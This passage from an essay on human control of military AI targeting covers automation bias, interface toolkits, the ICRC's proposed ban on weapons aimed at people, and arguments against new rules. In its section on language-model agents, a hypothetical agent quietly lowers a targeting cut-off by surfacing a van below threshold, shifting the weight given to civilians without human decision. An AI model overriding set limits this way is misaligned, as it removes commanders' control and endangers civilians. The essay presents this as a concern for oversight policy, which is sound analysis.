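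The toolkit recommends that a targeting screen offer several courses of action without nudging the officer towards one. It also recommends that the screen show which data led the software to mark a target, as the panel showing how much of the van's score depends on a phone does. The evidence that such explanations help is mixed. Most students who saw what the wolf classifier had relied on noticed the snow, but in 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. The toolkit also warns that too much information can overload the officer.

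Armed forces could also slow the work down or have more than one operator review each target. Suppose again that one officer catches 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations in a thousand. A second officer who worked independently and equally well would catch 16 of the remaining 80, so 64 wrong strikes would go ahead. But two people looking at the same screen may not work independently. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that pairs in a simulated cockpit made automation-bias errors as often as people working alone. The second officer would probably catch more errors if he started from the raw video.

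Making people think before they see the advice seems to help. In a 2021 experiment on choosing ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received an explanation, but they liked the designs least. This complicates the toolkit's practice of involving users in designing the interface, because officers might well choose the screen that makes it easiest to agree with the AI.

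The toolkit's practices on feedback are meant to help people learn from errors. In her statement to the UN exchanges in June, Bode (2026) recommended that operators be able to check the software's output against other intelligence, challenge it and report problems to the people who built it. If the officer learned that the rocket crew had sold the phone at a market, he could flag the phone, and analysts could recalculate the score of every other van linked to it. The toolkit also includes a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to preserve what people saw and did. Feedback addresses a real weakness, since the participants in Holbrook's experiments never found out that the robot's advice was random. But an army often cannot reach a destroyed vehicle to find out who was in it. Bode also concedes that the benefit depends on the organisation welcoming criticism.

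Another practice is for developers to record the limits of their training data and make sure people read and understand the record. In the farm truck case, a rule requiring that the captain receive the test findings would have given her the engineer's warning without any new technology.

All 54 practices come from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 experts, so the toolkit is good evidence of what experienced people recommend but weak evidence of how well the practices work. An armed force could test most of them quite cheaply by giving officers recorded cases with known answers. Wood, who defends a version of the tool view, was one of the experts. The toolkit does not necessarily represent every participant's opinion, but his involvement suggests that an instrumentalist can find the exercise worthwhile.

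*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to decide where people should exercise control. "Prior control" means deciding before a moral problem arises, and "real-time control" means deciding when it does. Prior control gives people time to think but less information about the situation, while real-time control gives them the latest information but perhaps no time to use it. The paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to make late changes. The captain had prior control because she chose the hour of the launch, but she also needed some way to call the munition back.

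Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make all the moral decisions and machines only to carry them out. A guided torpedo clearly meets this principle, because the crew chooses the target before firing. It is less clear whether an uncrewed vessel meets it if the vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The team admits that there is no sharp boundary and leaves such cases to expert judgement, so the principle is more useful to an engineer than to a lawyer drafting a treaty.

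### Agents built on language models

Measures meant to help an officer judge a recommendation may not work if software also selects what evidence to collect and show him. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) makes this argument about agents built on large language models. Such an agent plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and tries again until it reaches its goal. A commander could tell it in plain language that one of several trucks may contain a hostage. The agent might then find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

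Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful. She argues that the same features take decisions away from people.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone to look without asking | When there is enough evidence, and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | Combine video, patrol reports and intercepted messages | What ambiguous or conflicting evidence means |
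| Pursuit of goals | Divide an order into smaller tasks and change their priority | What the order requires in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Compare a new case with earlier ones | Which past events affect the assessment |

For example, suppose the cut-off for showing a van to the officer is 0.8, which treats a wrong strike as four times as bad as letting a crew escape. The agent has a stored record that tree shade once made a real rocket truck hard to recognise, so it shows the officer a van that scores only 0.7. A cut-off of 0.7 treats a wrong strike as only 2.3 times as bad (0.7 divided by 0.3). The agent has lowered the weight given to civilians without any person deciding to do so.

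Davidovic focuses on agents that combine intelligence or manage a battle where people may be killed. She acknowledges that it is unclear how much armed forces already use them this way, but the American defence department promised in its AI strategy of January 2026 to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She claims that these agents fail her minimum standard, which is that human judgement must help explain why an attack happened, and she answers three objections to this claim.

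One objection to Davidovic's argument is that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent. She replies that an agent that rewrites its own tasks and draws on a changing memory can move so far from its developers' and commanders' intentions that those intentions no longer explain the result. A second objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She thinks they would need another AI system to help, because there is too much to follow. The supervisors would then be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether the person targeted was a fighter.

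The third objection is that human judgement is sufficient because a person makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but the missing evidence caused the mistake. The comparison is good. Human staff have always selected what commanders see too, but when they do, at least one person has judged the evidence that the commander never receives.

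Her conclusion that human judgement becomes ineffectual is too strong for narrow tasks. If a commander orders an attack on a particular bridge and an agent only compares reports on whether the bridge is still standing, the order explains most of what happens. The conclusion is much more convincing when the order is to find rocket crews somewhere in a district.

Davidovic considers banning these agents from such work but calls a ban unrealistic, because armed forces are investing in them and businesses already use them for similar tasks. Wide civilian use alone is a weak reason, since states prohibit chlorine as a weapon even though factories use it every day. But an inspector would find an agent on a headquarters computer much harder to detect than a stock of chlorine shells.

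She proposes instead that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot be effective. They should develop better tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and require stronger oversight while the agents run. Some of the rules that govern an agent should not be left to the language model to interpret. Governments should also limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, with the limit depending on whether they want that judgement for safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions.

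A fixed rule could keep the cut-off at 0.8 whatever the agent remembers. A rule ensuring that the agent includes every relevant fact, such as the sale of the phone, would be much harder to write. Davidovic and Bode therefore give partly different advice. Bode wants to make the officer's agency real, while Davidovic thinks that in this part of the kill chain an officer's approval is little more than "window-dressing" and distracts governments from better protections. Davidovic still expects human control to improve safety in simpler systems, such as those that recognise targets for attack drones. The toolkit also acknowledges that agents will probably require changes to some of its practices.

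### Prohibiting weapons aimed at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning some autonomous weapons instead of improving how people use them. In its working paper for the Geneva talks in August 2026, the ICRC asked states to prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines.

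The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine such a weapon being used in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The weapon would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which are generally allowed to use lethal force only as a last resort, and to criminals and armed groups. An instrumentalist could accept a ban on these grounds because they concern errors and misuse.

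In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert objects that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". If that is wrong in itself, it would still be wrong if the weapon never hit a civilian. An instrumentalist can reply that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either. But the artilleryman who fires it can, and the objection is to a weapon that leaves nobody to consider the particular person it will kill.

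The ICRC also wants to limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a restriction that earlier Geneva drafts contained. Among the report's hypothetical cases, the battery firing at cruise missiles would remain lawful under the two proposals, but a munition that targeted white vans would not. The munition that killed the farmer and his son was searching for rocket launchers, which are military by nature, so neither proposal would have prevented that strike. Better testing might have, and the ICRC asked states to keep the draft's requirements for testing in realistic and varied conditions. Neither proposal covers the officer at the screen, because a person approves each of his strikes.

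### The case against new design rules

Military advantage is the most serious argument against strict rules. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want autonomy: an enemy may jam the radio link to a remotely controlled weapon, an attack may come too fast for a person to respond, and there may be too many machines for the available operators. They also warn that a vague ban on weapons without meaningful human control could irresponsibly restrict the forces that obey it. A state that limits its officers to six vans an hour may miss crews that an enemy without such a limit would have found, and lose soldiers to them. Such worries can lead states to abandon even an established ban, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did when they left the mine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

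Governments also argue that autonomy could spare civilians. In 2018 the United States told the Geneva group that autonomy could help munitions hit their intended targets, help commanders notice civilians, and reduce the need to fire quickly in self-defence. These gains are possible, but they depend on the weapon having the right target, since a precise strike on the wrong van still kills the people in it. Where precision does save lives, a rule that delays better software also leads to civilian deaths.

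Software is harder to inspect than most weapons. An inspector can count the bomblets in a cluster munition, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that requires human approval, and a technician could change it in minutes. States are also unlikely to show a rival their targeting code. This is a stronger objection to a treaty on interfaces than to national rules, because a defence ministry can inspect what it buys and refuse to pay for a panel that doesn't show its sources. Some bans in international law are useful even though they are hard to verify. The protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used such a weapon widely since states adopted it.

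Detailed rules can also become outdated. A treaty that prescribed today's best screen might prevent engineers from building a better one. The ICRC (2026) argues that new rules would benefit developers by giving them clarity and avoiding costly redesigns. That is plausible for a lasting rule, such as a ban on aiming autonomous weapons at people, but less so for a rule about what a panel must display. For interfaces, it would be better to require a result, such as a minimum share of planted errors that trained officers must catch, and let engineers decide how to achieve it.

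### Where the views still demand different rules

An instrumentalist could accept a requirement of that kind, along with most of the toolkit. A user who is responsible for a tool needs to know how it fails, and so has good reason to want test reports, clear displays and records of past errors. One delegation in Geneva argued this way, according to a UN transcript. It supported realistic simulations and wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" of the people using them.

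Instrumentalists and their critics would find it harder to agree on the pace of review. An instrumentalist would let the commander decide how many vans an officer reviews in an hour and hold her responsible for the result. A critic would set a limit that the commander could not lift without someone else's agreement, because the critic thinks her own display may sway her too.

Both views can justify training officers to work without the software, because an enemy may jam the network. But if the software became so reliable that officers almost never needed to work without it, an instrumentalist would have little reason to keep paying for the training. Schwarz would still have a reason, because she fears that moral judgement decays without practice.

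People would disagree most about an autonomous weapon that could distinguish fighters from civilians, and recognise surrender, more reliably than soldiers do. Heller would permit it wherever its users had proved this. The Red Cross's proposed text would still prohibit it, and so would anyone who thinks a person should be able to take pity on an enemy before killing him.
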